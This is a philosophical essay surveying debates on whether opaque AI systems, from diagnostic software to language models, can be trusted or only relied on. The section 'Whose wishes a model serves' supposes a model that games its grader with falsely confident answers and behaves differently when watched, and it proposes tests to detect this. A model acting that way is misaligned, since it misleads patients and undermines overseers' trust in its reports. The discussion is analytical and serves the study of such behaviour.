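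The recipe device is an easy case because a bad recipe spoils only one dinner, the user notices at once, and she tries the device hundreds of times. A prediction of schizophrenia may take years to check, and the patient gets only one. Duede argues that past performance alone, whether of deep learning in general or of one model on data from outside its training set, can never justify the belief that a deep learning model is reliable. That seems too sceptical about the recipe device, though a medical model may well be used on patients who differ from those in the test data. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies to similar doubts that induction always carries a risk of error, even in science done entirely by humans, so some uncertainty about an opaque system is no special reason to withhold trust. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) also defends trust in opaque systems, arguing that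 a military system that had always worked as intended in tests under many different conditions could earn at least three of the four broad kinds of trust that Malle and Ullman distinguish.

### Computational reliabilism

A good record is stronger evidence when it comes with an account of how people built and tested the system. This is roughly the idea of computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán has developed with several co-authors. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) contrasts two ways to justify belief in an algorithm's output. On the transparency view, a person is justified if someone has shown the path that led to the output and she has reason to believe this was the path. On Durán's view, she is justified if and only if the output came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time.

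Durán and Jongsma apply this to a black box that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because the system is reliable. They quote a more formal version, which in symbols is

P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable process that was lucky so far).

On this view, reliability is a propensity rather than just a track record. A reliable algorithm would usually give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up. But the inequality sets no minimum for the first probability, and being right most of the time, which is good enough for recipes, is far too low a standard for chemotherapy.

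The evidence for reliability comes from what Durán calls reliability indicators, which he divides into three types. The first is technical performance, which can be checked by comparing a program's results with known solutions and experimental data. The second is whether the system draws on established science, and the third is whether other researchers have scrutinised its results. For example, an AI system from the company BenevolentAI suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Durán and Pozzi describe how other scientists warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team then became more cautious about recommending it for them. This debate improved the grounds for using the suggestion without requiring anyone to examine the system's inner workings.

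Durán's account also explains why accuracy is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored about 0.95 on a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably believe that a person is a criminal because the network classified them as one. High accuracy scores are fairly easy to manufacture, and no science supports inferring from a face that someone is a criminal.

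This objection is convincing, but it also supports von Eschenbach's position. Durán can reject the classifier confidently because he knows that it uses only faces, which is a small insight into how it works. If he had known only that the same network was called a "crime predictor" and produced a score, the objection would have been much harder to make.

Durán and Pozzi acknowledge other difficulties with computational reliabilism. A cancer detection system that misses one patient's tumour still counts as reliable, and it is unclear whether her doctors may go on relying on it as before. People also rarely have all the relevant indicators, so they may give too much weight to the few they have. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that a system's accuracy is a poor guide to final outcomes, because the people who use it often struggle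 to oversee it. In his view, people must be able to explain the decision itself, which can be possible even when an opaque system has supported it.

### When interests diverge

Most of this debate is about whether a system is competent. Von Eschenbach also requires that it act on the trustor's behalf, and its record can mislead people about whether it does.

Suppose a hospital uses an opaque system to recommend drugs for high blood pressure. For five years it recommends the best drug for each patient. The hospital doesn't know that the developer trained the system to favour one company's products, which happen to be the best during those years. In the sixth year a rival brings out a better drug, and the system keeps recommending the favoured company's. The system resembles the merchant Trifonov, who served the officer well as long as their interests coincided.

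The five-year record was good evidence of competence. It was no evidence at all about whose interests the system served. Let *H* be the hypothesis that its recommendations follow patients' health, and *C* the hypothesis that they follow the company's sales. By Bayes' theorem,

P(*H* | record) / P(*C* | record) = [P(*H*) / P(*C*)] × [P(record | *H*) / P(record | *C*)].

If both hypotheses predict the same recommendations, the last ratio is 1, so the odds would not change even after fifty years of the same record.

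An explanation could have revealed the problem on the first day by showing that the manufacturer's name affected the recommendation, but a better test could have revealed it too. The hospital could have given the system invented cases in which a rival's drug was clearly better. *H* and *C* predict different answers in those cases, so the results would have strongly supported one over the other. The comparison of COMPAS scores by race was a test of this kind, because accurate scores might still treat racial groups unequally.

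A system's record can support the claim that it "acts on my behalf" if the record includes enough cases where interests conflict. Von Eschenbach grants that testing by experience can build confidence in a system's accuracy and consistency, but he doubts that it justifies trust where understanding why a system does something requires understanding how it does it. He seems to underrate such testing. His second premise is plausible if insight includes knowing what a system responds to, whether from an explanation or from well-chosen tests, but it is too strong if only an explanation counts as insight.

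Unlike a good explanation, testing can reveal a conflict only if someone thinks of it in advance. The hospital in the example had no reason to suspect the developer, and it can't test for every patient's private values. Durán and Jongsma discuss a system that ranks treatments by how far they extend life, and a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering. They argue that her problem comes from a lack of choice, not from opacity. If the system lists several treatments with their risks and side effects, and her doctor talks them through with her, she can choose by her own values without knowing how the system ranked them.

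### Whether explanation leaves room for trust

Some critics make nearly the opposite objection, that someone who can see and check everything no longer needs to trust. Onora O'Neill warned in her Reith Lectures about trying to restore public trust through ever tighter control.

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, examine whether explanations support doctors' trust in medical AI. They define full trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring because one believes it is trustworthy. A doctor who has used a system many times, learned its typical errors and discussed it with its engineers may trust it in this sense. A doctor who stops checking because the interface is pleasant also trusts it, but without justification. Explanations would support trust only if they justified a doctor's belief that the system is trustworthy and led her to monitor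 it less for that reason. Ferrario and Loi doubt that they do, because a doctor typically uses an explanation to decide whether a suspicious output is a mistake, which is itself a form of monitoring.

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* describes the same conflict as one between two attitudes that a person can hardly hold at once. To benefit from an explanation, she has to examine it critically, whereas trust involves putting questions about reliability out of mind.

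A doctor can, however, examine explanations first and rely on the software without monitoring it later. When the patient asked why she didn't need a biopsy, a good answer might have let her stop worrying and go home. Similarly, a doctor might study heatmaps for her first 200 cases, confirm that the software responds to moles and not to rulers, and then check the heatmaps only occasionally. Ferrario and Loi could reply that the software's reliability is then what justifies her trust. But the heatmaps are part of how she knows it is reliable, and she can learn something from them about new cases that she couldn't learn from a count of successes. Von Eschenbach asks for enough insight to make trust fitting, and a doctor who has that insight can still do a great deal of her work without monitoring the software.

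One person can also scrutinize an AI system while another trusts it. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, holds that explanations serve both the warranted trust of people who receive decisions and the autonomy of those who make them. Ferrario and Loi likewise think that explanations may support the public's trust in a doctor and her software together, because the public can expect a doctor who doesn't fully trust the software to catch some of its errors.

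Explanations are unlikely to make trust unnecessary. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search through a network of knowledge for a path from what the listener knows to what she wants explained. The search can fail even when both sides have complete knowledge, communicate perfectly and want the same outcome, and it may be harder when the explainer knows more. If this is right, some trust will always be needed where explanations fail.

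### Language models that give reasons

Von Eschenbach's third premise, that deep learning systems do not give the trustor insight, fitted Deep Patient well but fits today's language models less obviously. Someone who asks one about a mole can also ask why it gave that answer and get reasons in plain English. Many models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Both look like the local why-explanations he wanted, in the everyday terms he thought non-specialists needed. If the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer, his third premise is now false of some of the most widely used AI systems.

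A reason can be good without having played any part in the decision. *Justifiability and AI* draws on a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. A doctor who skips a biopsy because he wants to go home early may truthfully say that the mole is small. He has given a normative reason and concealed the motivating one. Boge holds that an explanation is trustworthy only if it reflects the process behind the prediction, and a fluent answer can fail to do so.

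*Justifiability and AI* notes that algorithms used to approximate a black box after it has made its decisions are criticised for merely rationalising them. A language model's stated reasons are open to the same suspicion. If the model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down, its explanation may be sensible but leave out what determined the answer.

The third premise now needs to be weakened to the claim that these systems' stated reasons may offer some insight, but the trustor can't easily tell how much of it is accurate.

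She can partly test a model's explanation. Suppose the model advises her not to worry about her mole because it hasn't changed. She can start a new conversation, say that the mole has doubled in size, and see whether the advice changes. If it stays the same, the stated reason probably had little effect on the advice. A change would show that growth affects the advice, though factors missing from the explanation may affect it too.

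## Whether an AI system can be trusted at all

Von Eschenbach's first premise lets a trustee be "someone or something". Many philosophers would stop him there. The software that assessed the patient's mole might be accurate, thoroughly tested and able to explain every result, and in their view she still couldn't trust it, because software isn't the kind of thing that anyone can trust. Their argument is roughly this:

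1. It is fitting to trust something only if it can have goodwill, make commitments or respond to being trusted.
2. AI systems can do none of these things.
3. Therefore, it is not fitting to trust AI systems, and people can only rely on them.

The objector does not have to choose between Baier, Hawley and Jones, because premise 1 requires only one of the three capacities. Premise 2 must therefore rule out all three for AI systems.

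Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, call a version of this argument the "conceptual nonsense objection". The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's 2019 guidelines and then called their guiding idea, trustworthy AI, conceptual nonsense. Zanotti and his co-authors stress that, on this view, AI systems are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, just as a number has no colour. The word "untrustworthy" applies instead to someone like a doctor who wishes his patients harm.

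### What Ryan and Al think is missing

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, breaks trust into five components. When A trusts B to do X, A is confident that B will do it, believes that B is competent, is vulnerable to what B does, may feel betrayed if B fails, and thinks that B has the right kind of motive. Ryan accepts that AI can satisfy the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability. For example, a passenger can be confident in a competent self-driving car and is vulnerable to what it does. But the car has no goodwill toward her and nobody can hold it responsible for a crash, so he thinks it cannot satisfy the conditions of motive and betrayal. Some theorists define trust as a rational prediction of what the trustee will do, whatever the motive. AI can meet that standard, but Ryan regards this as reliance rather than trust.

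Ryan also says that the components come in degrees and that a relationship needs "many" of them to count as trust, and three out of five might well be many. He could reasonably answer that motive separates trust from reliance, so its absence matters more than a shortage of confidence. But his whole argument would then depend on the motive condition, which his opponents reject.

Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, gives a reason for having such a condition. Drawing on work by Jones and Simpson, Al argues that people need the concept of trust because trust helps them overcome their vulnerabilities. It can do this only if trustees respond to it. A patient's trust gives her some protection if her doctor takes more care because she is counting on him, whereas trusting his camera doesn't change how the camera works.

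Defenders of trust in AI point out that people say they trust guide dogs and institutions, neither of which is a person, and ask why software should be different. Al replies that animals and institutions could be responsive to trust, whereas narrow AI systems, those built for specific tasks, cannot. This reply does not account for trust in a prosthetic leg, another example that defenders use. Al would presumably have to say that the wearer only relies on the leg, even if she would describe her attitude as trust.

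Technical progress could weaken Al's version of the objection more than Ryan's. Suppose a patient tells a language model that she can't see a doctor for a month and has nobody else to ask. If the model then questions her more closely and warns her more plainly about danger signs, her dependence has changed its behaviour. Al could say that the model is responding to her words and not to her trust, but a doctor also learns that a patient is counting on him largely from what she says. To keep the distinction, Al would need to explain what a response to trust involves beyond the right changes in behaviour across many situations. Ryan's objection would be unaffected, because a model could make all these changes without any goodwill.

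*Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) surveys several other objectors who leave open the possibility of trusting AI. Margit Sutrop describes trust as a two-way process in which the trustee expresses competence, goodwill and commitment. She allows that people might trust a "human-like AI", though not a tool for a specific task. Language models can already express all three qualities, but so can a con artist, so expressing them cannot be enough by itself. Joanna Bryson holds that trust is possible only between peers, and that AI systems and humans are not peers. She probably means beings who can make promises to each other, since a patient can trust her surgeon without being the surgeon's equal in knowledge or power. On that reading, her objection is close to Hawley's requirement of commitment.

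### Whether vulnerability is enough

Von Eschenbach briefly answers the charge that trusting technology is a category mistake. He first observes that as machines become more sophisticated, the line between artefact and person becomes less clear, to the point where some machines might deserve moral consideration. This doesn't help him much, because something can deserve a great deal of moral consideration, as a baby does, without being fit to be trusted with a task such as diagnosis.

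He puts more weight on a second point, that people already deal with AI in ethically significant ways and are increasingly vulnerable to it. Ryan wouldn't dispute this. He lists physical vulnerability to self-driving cars, emotional vulnerability to care robots and financial vulnerability to the systems that banks and insurers use, and adds that people who never chose to delegate anything to AI are vulnerable too. He still concludes that people can only rely on AI, not trust it.

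Vulnerability by itself can't turn reliance into trust. A climber who relies on a snow slope to hold is vulnerable, but an avalanche wouldn't betray her. Von Eschenbach would say that a defendant's vulnerability to COMPAS has moral significance and the climber's doesn't. That seems right, but the significance comes from the court, which chose to use the tool and owes the defendant equal treatment. His vulnerability shows that somebody has duties to him, but not that the software does.

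Al and von Eschenbach both start from human vulnerability but reach opposite conclusions. Al argues that because people are vulnerable, they need to direct their trust to those who can respond to it, and that trusting a machine would leave them as exposed as before. Von Eschenbach's own account of trust arguably supports Al's conclusion. On his account, a trustor expects the trustee to be aware of her interests and not to take advantage of her. This expectation makes sense only if the trustee could be aware of those interests. His short answer therefore needs support, either from an account of how software could meet that expectation or from his proposal to trust the wider socio-technical system.

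### Agency and obligation without goodwill

Some philosophers attack premise 2 by lowering the standard for being an agent. Durán and Pozzi report that Starke and colleagues use the example of the Berlin key, which can't be taken out of the lock until the door is locked. Because the key helps to make residents lock up, they count it as an agent in a weak sense, and they argue that an AI system is at least as much of one. They then assess trust in AI by its reliability, its competence and its "intentions", again in a weak sense. A system that discriminates gives people less reason to trust its intentions. But an agent in this weak sense needn't be able to wrong anybody. The key counts as an agent, yet it doesn't wrong a resident who forgets it and is locked out.

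Simion and Kelp published a more promising proposal in 2023 and defended it against four critics a year later. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) define being trustworthy to do something as being disposed to meet one's obligations to do it. This does not require goodwill, although *Beyond the algorithm* notes that on their view goodwill can make someone more trustworthy.

A machine gets its obligations from its functions. Kelp and Simion compare the machine to a human heart. Because the heart's function is to pump blood, it should beat at a certain rate and, when properly connected to arteries and veins, pump blood. An artefact can get a function from its designer's intentions (a design function) or from a history of success that explains why people keep making it (an etiological function). The mole software probably has both. Its makers designed it to tell melanomas from harmless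 moles, and clinics keep buying it because it does. The software is therefore trustworthy at that task to the extent that it is disposed to do it as it should.

Fei Song objects that people would then be able to feel betrayed by machines. Kelp and Simion reply that this isn't obviously absurd. They argue that betrayal differs from disappointment in that the trustor was entitled to expect something of the trustee in a normative sense, as well as to predict it. Since a machine's functions set norms for it, its users are entitled to normative expectations of it. They add that people ordinarily talk of trusting a well-maintained car and distrusting a neighbour's wreck, and that anyone who thinks cars can't be trusted has to explain why so many people are wrong.

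But this reply also applies to the shelf that gave way under the vase. Shelves have the function of holding things up, so the owner was entitled, in Kelp and Simion's sense, to expect this one to do so, and could feel betrayed by it after all. Kelp and Simion might accept that, but then the betrayal test no longer separates the patient's complaint against her doctor from her complaint against his camera. A function seems to supply a standard for grading a device, which is less than a duty that the device owes to someone. Dong-yong Choi similarly argues that having a function doesn't entail being obliged to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion answer that the norm applies only to a device working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody ever installs hasn't failed in any obligation. This deals with idle satnavs, but it doesn't explain why a function should create an obligation.

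J. Adam Carter poses the hardest case for their account as a dilemma. Some AI systems, such as diagnostic software, have the function of representing the world correctly. Others have practical functions, such as keeping people watching (YouTube's recommender system) or writing useful programs (DeepMind's AlphaCode). If only the function of representing things correctly creates the relevant obligations, AlphaCode can't count as trustworthy however well it does its job. If practical functions create them too, the recommender may be maximally trustworthy while it spreads conspiracy theories, so long as people keep watching.

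Kelp and Simion choose the second option and accept the result. Their account implies only that the recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching. It isn't trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories, because that was never its function. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who swiftly carries out a killing his boss ordered. Moral norms apply to the people who use the recommender, and may give them reason to modify it or stop using it, but those norms don't affect how trustworthy it is.

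The comparison is apt, and it shows that Simion and Kelp's account leaves out whom the trustee serves. The boss can trust the gang member, but the man he has come to kill cannot. Likewise, YouTube has reason to count on its recommender, but that gives a viewer no reason to think it serves her. Von Eschenbach's condition requires the trustee to act on behalf of a particular trustor. Simion and Kelp may have shown that a machine can meet a norm without having a will, but a machine can meet a norm perfectly and still serve someone else's interests. Rune Nyrup tries to close this gap by deriving an AI system's obligations from the norms that ought to govern the social practice it takes part in. Kelp and Simion object that machines have also replaced people in factories, yet nobody thinks moral norms therefore apply to factory machines.

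### Trust as reliance without monitoring

Ferrario and his co-authors define trust in a medical AI system without appealing to obligations. On their account, a doctor has "simple trust" in the system when she is willing to rely on it without seeking further information about whether it can do the job. This depends only on the doctor, so she can trust a system that is not trustworthy. If she also believes that the system is trustworthy, she has the fuller kind of trust that Ferrario and Loi later used in asking whether explanations support trust.

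Under this definition, trust in AI is clearly possible, and it is easy to study because an observer can record how often a doctor checks the system. But Durán and Pozzi doubt that the definition describes anything more than reliance. People rely on many things, such as seat belts, without monitoring them, and calling this trust seems to add nothing.

People can also rely on an AI system without monitoring it and still not trust it. One doctor might stop checking the software because she has grown confident in it, while another thinks poorly of it but has too many patients to find time to check. Ferrario could say that the second doctor isn't *willing* to go without checking, since she would check if she had time. That seems a fair reading of the definition, but it makes the doctor's reasons part of what trust is. Someone can then ask whether those reasons include a belief about how the system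 will treat her patients' interests, which is the question the definition was supposed to avoid.

### Giving a system discretion

Philip Nickel keeps the moral expectation but does not place the obligation on the AI system itself. On his account, which Durán and Pozzi also describe, a doctor trusts an AI system when she gives it discretion, a limited authority to settle a question she would otherwise have to settle herself, and expects both that it will work well and that it ought to. For example, a doctor may let a system's estimates of how likely patients are to need intensive care after surgery guide how she allocates beds. She is entitled to expect that the system will do what it was built for, in a way that respects values such as fairness.

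If the system fails the doctor, Nickel thinks that its developers have let her down, not the system itself. The obligation concerns how the system performs, but the developers bear it, and the doctor trusts them "through the AI application". This explains why her feeling of betrayal could be appropriate even if the software has no mind. The account also fits newer systems quite well, since a clinic that lets an AI agent reorder its medicines has handed over much more discretion than one that only reads an estimate off a screen.

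Durán and Pozzi object that Nickel leaves it unclear whom the doctor trusts. If the developers have all the obligations, perhaps she trusts them and merely relies on their product. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, which finds Nickel's proposal convincing, calls it a "reductive approach", which suggests that even sympathetic readers take the trust to be in people. The hardest case for Nickel is probably a failure that no developer could have foreseen. Suppose the makers of the intensive-care system tested it carefully and it still underestimates the risk for patients with a rare combination of conditions. The system has failed to meet the doctor's expectation, but nobody has broken an obligation. Nickel could say that her trust turned out badly without anyone betraying it, as happens when a careful surgeon loses a patient. But in that case the patient trusted the surgeon himself,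 and it's hard to say what the doctor trusted here apart from developers who did nothing wrong.

### Which concept of trust to use

Ferrario (2025) calls it "somewhat disheartening" that philosophers were still arguing about reliance and trust in AI at the end of 2025. The debate may have stalled because they mostly agree about what software can do but disagree about what to call people's attitude to it. Zanotti et al. observe that philosophers have no agreed list of cases of trust for testing a definition, so each side can dismiss the other's examples.

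Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, treats whether an AI system can be trusted as a question of conceptual engineering, that is, of which concept of trust people would do best to use. He requires a good concept to distinguish trust from reliance, help explain things, fit people's emotional responses, and make sense of distrust. A concept that applies only to agents separates trust from reliance well, but Viehoff points out that defenders of such narrow concepts have overlooked the consequences for distrust.

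Distrust is more than the absence of trust, because it involves criticism. Durán and Pozzi note that a patient neither trusts nor distrusts her doctor to mend her car. If software can't be trusted because it is the wrong kind of thing, then it can't be distrusted either, and a defendant who says he distrusts COMPAS makes the same mistake as someone who trusts it. The strict objection would also rule out Pritchard's (2026) title, *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, if he means it literally.

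Ryan could tell the defendant to call COMPAS unreliable instead, and sometimes that would be enough. But the hospital system that favoured one company's blood-pressure drugs was highly reliable from the company's point of view, and it was very accurate during the first five years. A patient who learned how its developer had trained it would have a complaint other than that it makes mistakes. "I don't trust it" expresses that complaint quite well, because it implies that the system served someone else's interests. She could also say that she distrusts the developer, but she may not know who that is, and the developer may have sold the system and gone out of business while the system kept recommending the same drugs.

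This seems a good reason to let people speak of distrusting machines. It is a weaker reason to think that machines can deserve trust, since the word "untrustworthy" may be useful as a warning even if no machine ever deserves to be called trustworthy. Kelp and Simion offer a practical argument that machines can deserve trust. Some AI systems now diagnose certain cancers much better than doctors do, and patients will lose out if they refuse to use them. An account on which such systems can be trustworthy would help to explain why it is rational to trust them. Kelp and Simion consider the suggestion that patients could simply rely on the software, and answer that people may be unwilling to rely on what they don't trust. That may be true, but it concerns how to get people to use good software. Patients who came to trust the software because philosophers had widened a definition would have learned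 nothing new about it.

Ryan wants to replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", partly because he thinks talk of trust makes people see machines as human and lets companies avoid responsibility. Freiman has some sympathy with critics of the phrase but predicts that they will fail to displace it, because legislators, investors and engineers already use it widely. He thinks correcting them would waste ethicists' limited time. He suggests that philosophers instead study who benefits when institutions ask for trust, and pay attention to distrust, which can reveal an abuse of power.

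Zanotti and his co-authors defend the notion of "trustworthy AI" because it covers ethical matters that accuracy leaves out. For instance, algorithms that detect skin cancer have matched or outperformed doctors in tests, but some have done significantly worse on dark skin. Calling such a system "reliable" because of its test results would hide this. They propose that trust in people and trust in AI are different notions with a common core. Both require reliability and something more, and both matter when the person trusting is vulnerable and can't be sure of the outcome. The additional factor might be goodwill or a sense of duty in a person, while in an AI system it is features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy.

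Their proposal answers Metzinger by making the phrase meaningful. It doesn't show that "trustworthy" is a better word than "reliable and fair", and they admit that a completely different word could be used instead. Their additional factor for AI also differs from von Eschenbach's. A loan system can be fair and transparent to every applicant while serving only the bank, and an applicant who knows this has no reason to think it acts on her behalf.

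### Whose wishes a model serves

Von Eschenbach's definition of trust requires good reason to believe that the trustee would act on the trustor's behalf. Whether the trustee would act this way is partly a question of behaviour, which researchers can test. The definition doesn't mention goodwill.

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers intend the scores to reflect what they and the users want. As long as the scores do, a model that aims for high scores behaves just like one that aims to help the user, much as the blood-pressure system recommended the best drugs for five years.

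Suppose, though, that the grader prefers confident answers, but a patient would be better off hearing that the model isn't sure about her mole. A model that aims to help her would tell her so, while one that aims to please the grader would sound certain. The second model resembles the broker who bought wind farms for the commission. Its earlier answers would have given her no warning, because they suited both her and the grader.

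Researchers can look for such conflicts, but a trustor also needs the trustee to behave well in situations that nobody has foreseen. If a developer trains a model on cases like those in a test, the model may learn only to pass the test. A good result is stronger evidence if the test differs greatly from anything in its training.

Even perfect test results wouldn't settle whether a model has goodwill. If a future model sided with its users in every conflict that researchers could devise, it would have a stable disposition to act in their interests. But a healthy immune system has one too, and it defends a person against thousands of infections, including new ones, without caring about her. A bad result wouldn't rule out goodwill either, since a doctor may give in to pressure from a drug company and still wish his patients well.

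More tests could narrow the question. Jones excluded fear as a trustworthy motive because a frightened person would stop caring once the threat had lifted. That is a claim about what someone would do in other circumstances, and researchers can change a model's circumstances much more easily than a person's. They can tell it that nobody is watching, or that the grading criteria have changed. If it keeps helping the user in these cases, fear of a low score becomes a poor explanation of its behaviour. Von Eschenbach also wants the trustor's values to be among the trustee's reasons, and such experiments could show whether those values affect the model's behaviour in the right way. For someone who understands reasons in this practical way, premise 2 of the argument against trusting AI could eventually prove false. Someone who follows Baier will still ask whether there is anyone there to wish the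 user well, which evidence of good behaviour cannot settle.

Hawley's requirement of commitment raises a different problem. A language model can tell a patient that it will keep her photograph private, and it may be strongly disposed to do so. But if the photograph leaks, the model can't compensate her or answer for it in court, so she will have to take her complaint to the company that runs it.

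## Trust in the people and institutions around an AI system

Von Eschenbach proposes that the object of trust is the whole socio-technical system. He thinks it is too simple to ask only whether people can trust machines, because they usually deal with a machine through other people. Similarly, a patient whose photograph leaks will complain to a company, so she had reason to consider the company when she decided whom to trust.

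In von Eschenbach's account, the members of such a system include the AI tool, its users, designers, programmers and operators, the people whose data the tool uses, the decision subjects whom its results affect, and the examiners who audit it. They know different things and do different jobs, but he thinks a shared understanding of the system's purpose unites them.

Other writers have made similar proposals. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, argue that people can trust AI only in an analogical sense, and only because it belongs to a network of human agents. They want the regulatory definition of trustworthy AI to cover everyone who builds a system or produces the information it uses. Isaac (2025), in *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, also directs trust at the whole system, but he limits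 it to trust in the system's knowledge, and not its moral character, because many people would hesitate to treat AI systems as moral agents. That reason is weak when the system includes doctors and hospital managers, who are moral agents.

### The cancer diagnosis

Von Eschenbach's example is a hospital that uses deep learning to diagnose cancer and predict how it will progress. The system includes the patient, his doctor, technicians, hospital administrators, insurers, and the AI tools with their designers and operators. The patient cannot understand the neural network, but he can judge whether his doctor is expert, reliable, and acting on his behalf. If he trusts her, he will be willing to accept her judgement about the software. She in turn trusts the judgement of a technician, who "presumably can understand" the why-explanations that explainable AI provides. The network may remain a black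 box to the patient, because he deals with it only through his doctor.

Each step here relies on expert testimony, and von Eschenbach acknowledges its limits. When someone accepts an expert's word about a black box, "strictly speaking" she trusts the expert. She has no independent grounds for judging the box, so she uses the expert's judgement instead of her own.

Von Eschenbach's "social vetting" is the same thing on a larger scale. A group, presumably of experts, tests a device, pools its members' experience and decides whether the device is trustworthy. For instance, radiologists at twenty hospitals might compare notes on a scanner for a year and then recommend it. He observes that a person can remain sceptical of the device and still accept its results on the group's recommendation. Her reasons for accepting them are then reasons for trusting the group, so vetting helps only people who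 already have such reasons.

He also borrows the term "web of trust" from the philosopher Massimo Durante, who says it rests on "circular informational causality", an obscure phrase that seems to mean that information flows both forward and back through the system. If a biopsy finds a tumour that the software missed, the doctor tells the technician, who reads the next explanation more warily and reports the error to the developer. Von Eschenbach concludes that trust in technology is a social phenomenon, not a relationship between one person and one artefact.

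Von Eschenbach concludes that explainable AI alone cannot justify most people's trust, though he discusses methods for making models interpretable at length and says that making black boxes more transparent will remain essential. He tells ethicists and practitioners to turn their attention to the socio-technical system, recommends ethics-based auditing, and says that the companies and institutions that develop and use AI must themselves earn people's trust. Some readers overlook this half of his article. Bareis, in *The trustification of AI*, complains that the debate about trustworthy AI has fixated on technical methods and lost track of the social conditions of trust, and cites von Eschenbach among those who discuss methods for making models interpretable. One of the four parts of Bareis's own account places AI in a network of actors, from programmers to the gatekeepers of online platforms,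 which is close to what von Eschenbach proposes.

### Double standards and decisions that need explaining

Von Eschenbach uses the proposal to answer two objections to demanding transparency. John Zerilli and his co-authors argue that the demand holds machines to a higher standard than people. A doctor can justify a decision with ordinary reasons, and nobody asks her to explain what her neurons did, but critics of AI want more transparency than some machines can provide. Von Eschenbach replies that the standard should apply to the whole system of people and machines. Most people will hear about the machine from an expert, who will give reasons in everyday terms.

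This reply partly moves the problem elsewhere. The doctor may tell her patient in plain English that he needs a biopsy because the software found something suspicious, but somebody still has to work out what that was. Von Eschenbach could more simply point out that he asks only for the reasons for a particular decision, from machines and doctors alike. He applies the same standard to both, though it may be harder for machines to meet.

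Scott Robbins objects that people want explanations to keep human control over decisions, and need them only where something moral is at stake. He concludes that if a decision needs an explanation, AI shouldn't be making it. Von Eschenbach is willing to grant the premises. He agrees that low-risk decisions need no explanation, and that handing a high-stakes decision to a completely opaque and unexplained AI would be morally problematic. But he argues that the AI is not the only decision-maker in the cancer case, and that people can use AI in high-stakes decisions if they are justified in trusting the system as a whole.

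Whether this answers Robbins's objection depends on how much the people in the system contribute. Suppose a doctor has eight minutes per patient and has confirmed all of the software's last 500 recommendations. She signs the decision, but the software in effect makes it, and Robbins would be right to object. A hospital could test whether she is exercising real judgement by giving her some scans with deliberately wrong recommendations and seeing if she catches most of them.

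### Whose insight counts

The proposal is hard to reconcile with von Eschenbach's condition for trust, which requires the trustor to have some insight into how and why the trustee acts. The cancer patient has no such insight into the network. Either it is enough for somebody in the chain to have it, or the patient trusts the people but not the AI. Von Eschenbach seems to want both. He says that trust based on testimony is, strictly speaking, trust in the expert, but he also says that making socio-technical systems more trustworthy will "thereby increase trust in AI".

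Von Eschenbach's own example of COMPAS shows that it isn't enough for someone in the chain to have insight into the system. The company that sold the tool knew its formula, yet he argues that members of the public could not be sure the tool was acting on their behalf. The trustor must also have good reason to trust the person with the insight, and that person must be someone who would pass on bad news. Von Eschenbach could revise his condition to require that the trustor have either her own insight or the word of someone who has it and whom she fittingly trusts. COMPAS would still fail the revised condition, and the cancer case would pass if the technician is honest and understands the explanations.

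Von Eschenbach could also keep the condition as it stands and accept that the patient trusts only people. The patient has the required insight into his doctor, because she can tell him her reasons, and he relies on the software because she recommends it. This reading better fits the article's conclusion that people can have good reasons to trust the experts and organisations that use black boxes for them. He would have to give up the claim that trust in AI itself increases, and those who say that people can only rely on machines, not trust them, would have little left to dispute. That seems acceptable, since the patient's practical question is whether to go ahead with the treatment.

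On either reading, if the doctor uses the software only because it has usually been right, the patient's confidence in it depends on a track record, which von Eschenbach thought was not enough for trust. But the doctor can supply some of what the record leaves out. She knows that this patient is 84 and dreads surgery, and she can notice when a recommendation that suits most patients doesn't suit him.

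### When members want different things

Von Eschenbach says that everyone in the cancer case has a common interest in treating disease "in the most efficient and effective manner possible". But efficiency and effectiveness can conflict. Suppose the software gives each scan a probability of cancer, and the hospital has to set the threshold at which the doctor orders a biopsy. Among 10,000 patients, lowering the threshold from 5 percent to 2 percent would find 12 more cancers and require 400 more biopsies, 388 of them on people without cancer.

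The insurer pays for the biopsies, so it may prefer 5 percent, especially if patients tend to change insurers before an undetected cancer becomes expensive. The hospital already has a six-week queue. The vendor would like whichever threshold looks best in its advertising. A patient whose scan shows a 3 percent risk might well want the biopsy. All of them can sincerely say they want to treat cancer efficiently and effectively, so the patient can't tell from that shared goal which threshold they will choose.

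Isaac points out that developers may use "trust" to mean confidence in the knowledge and processes behind a system, while users take it to mean honesty or benevolence. If a vendor calls its product trustworthy because every stage of development has been documented, a patient could take this as a promise to look after her.

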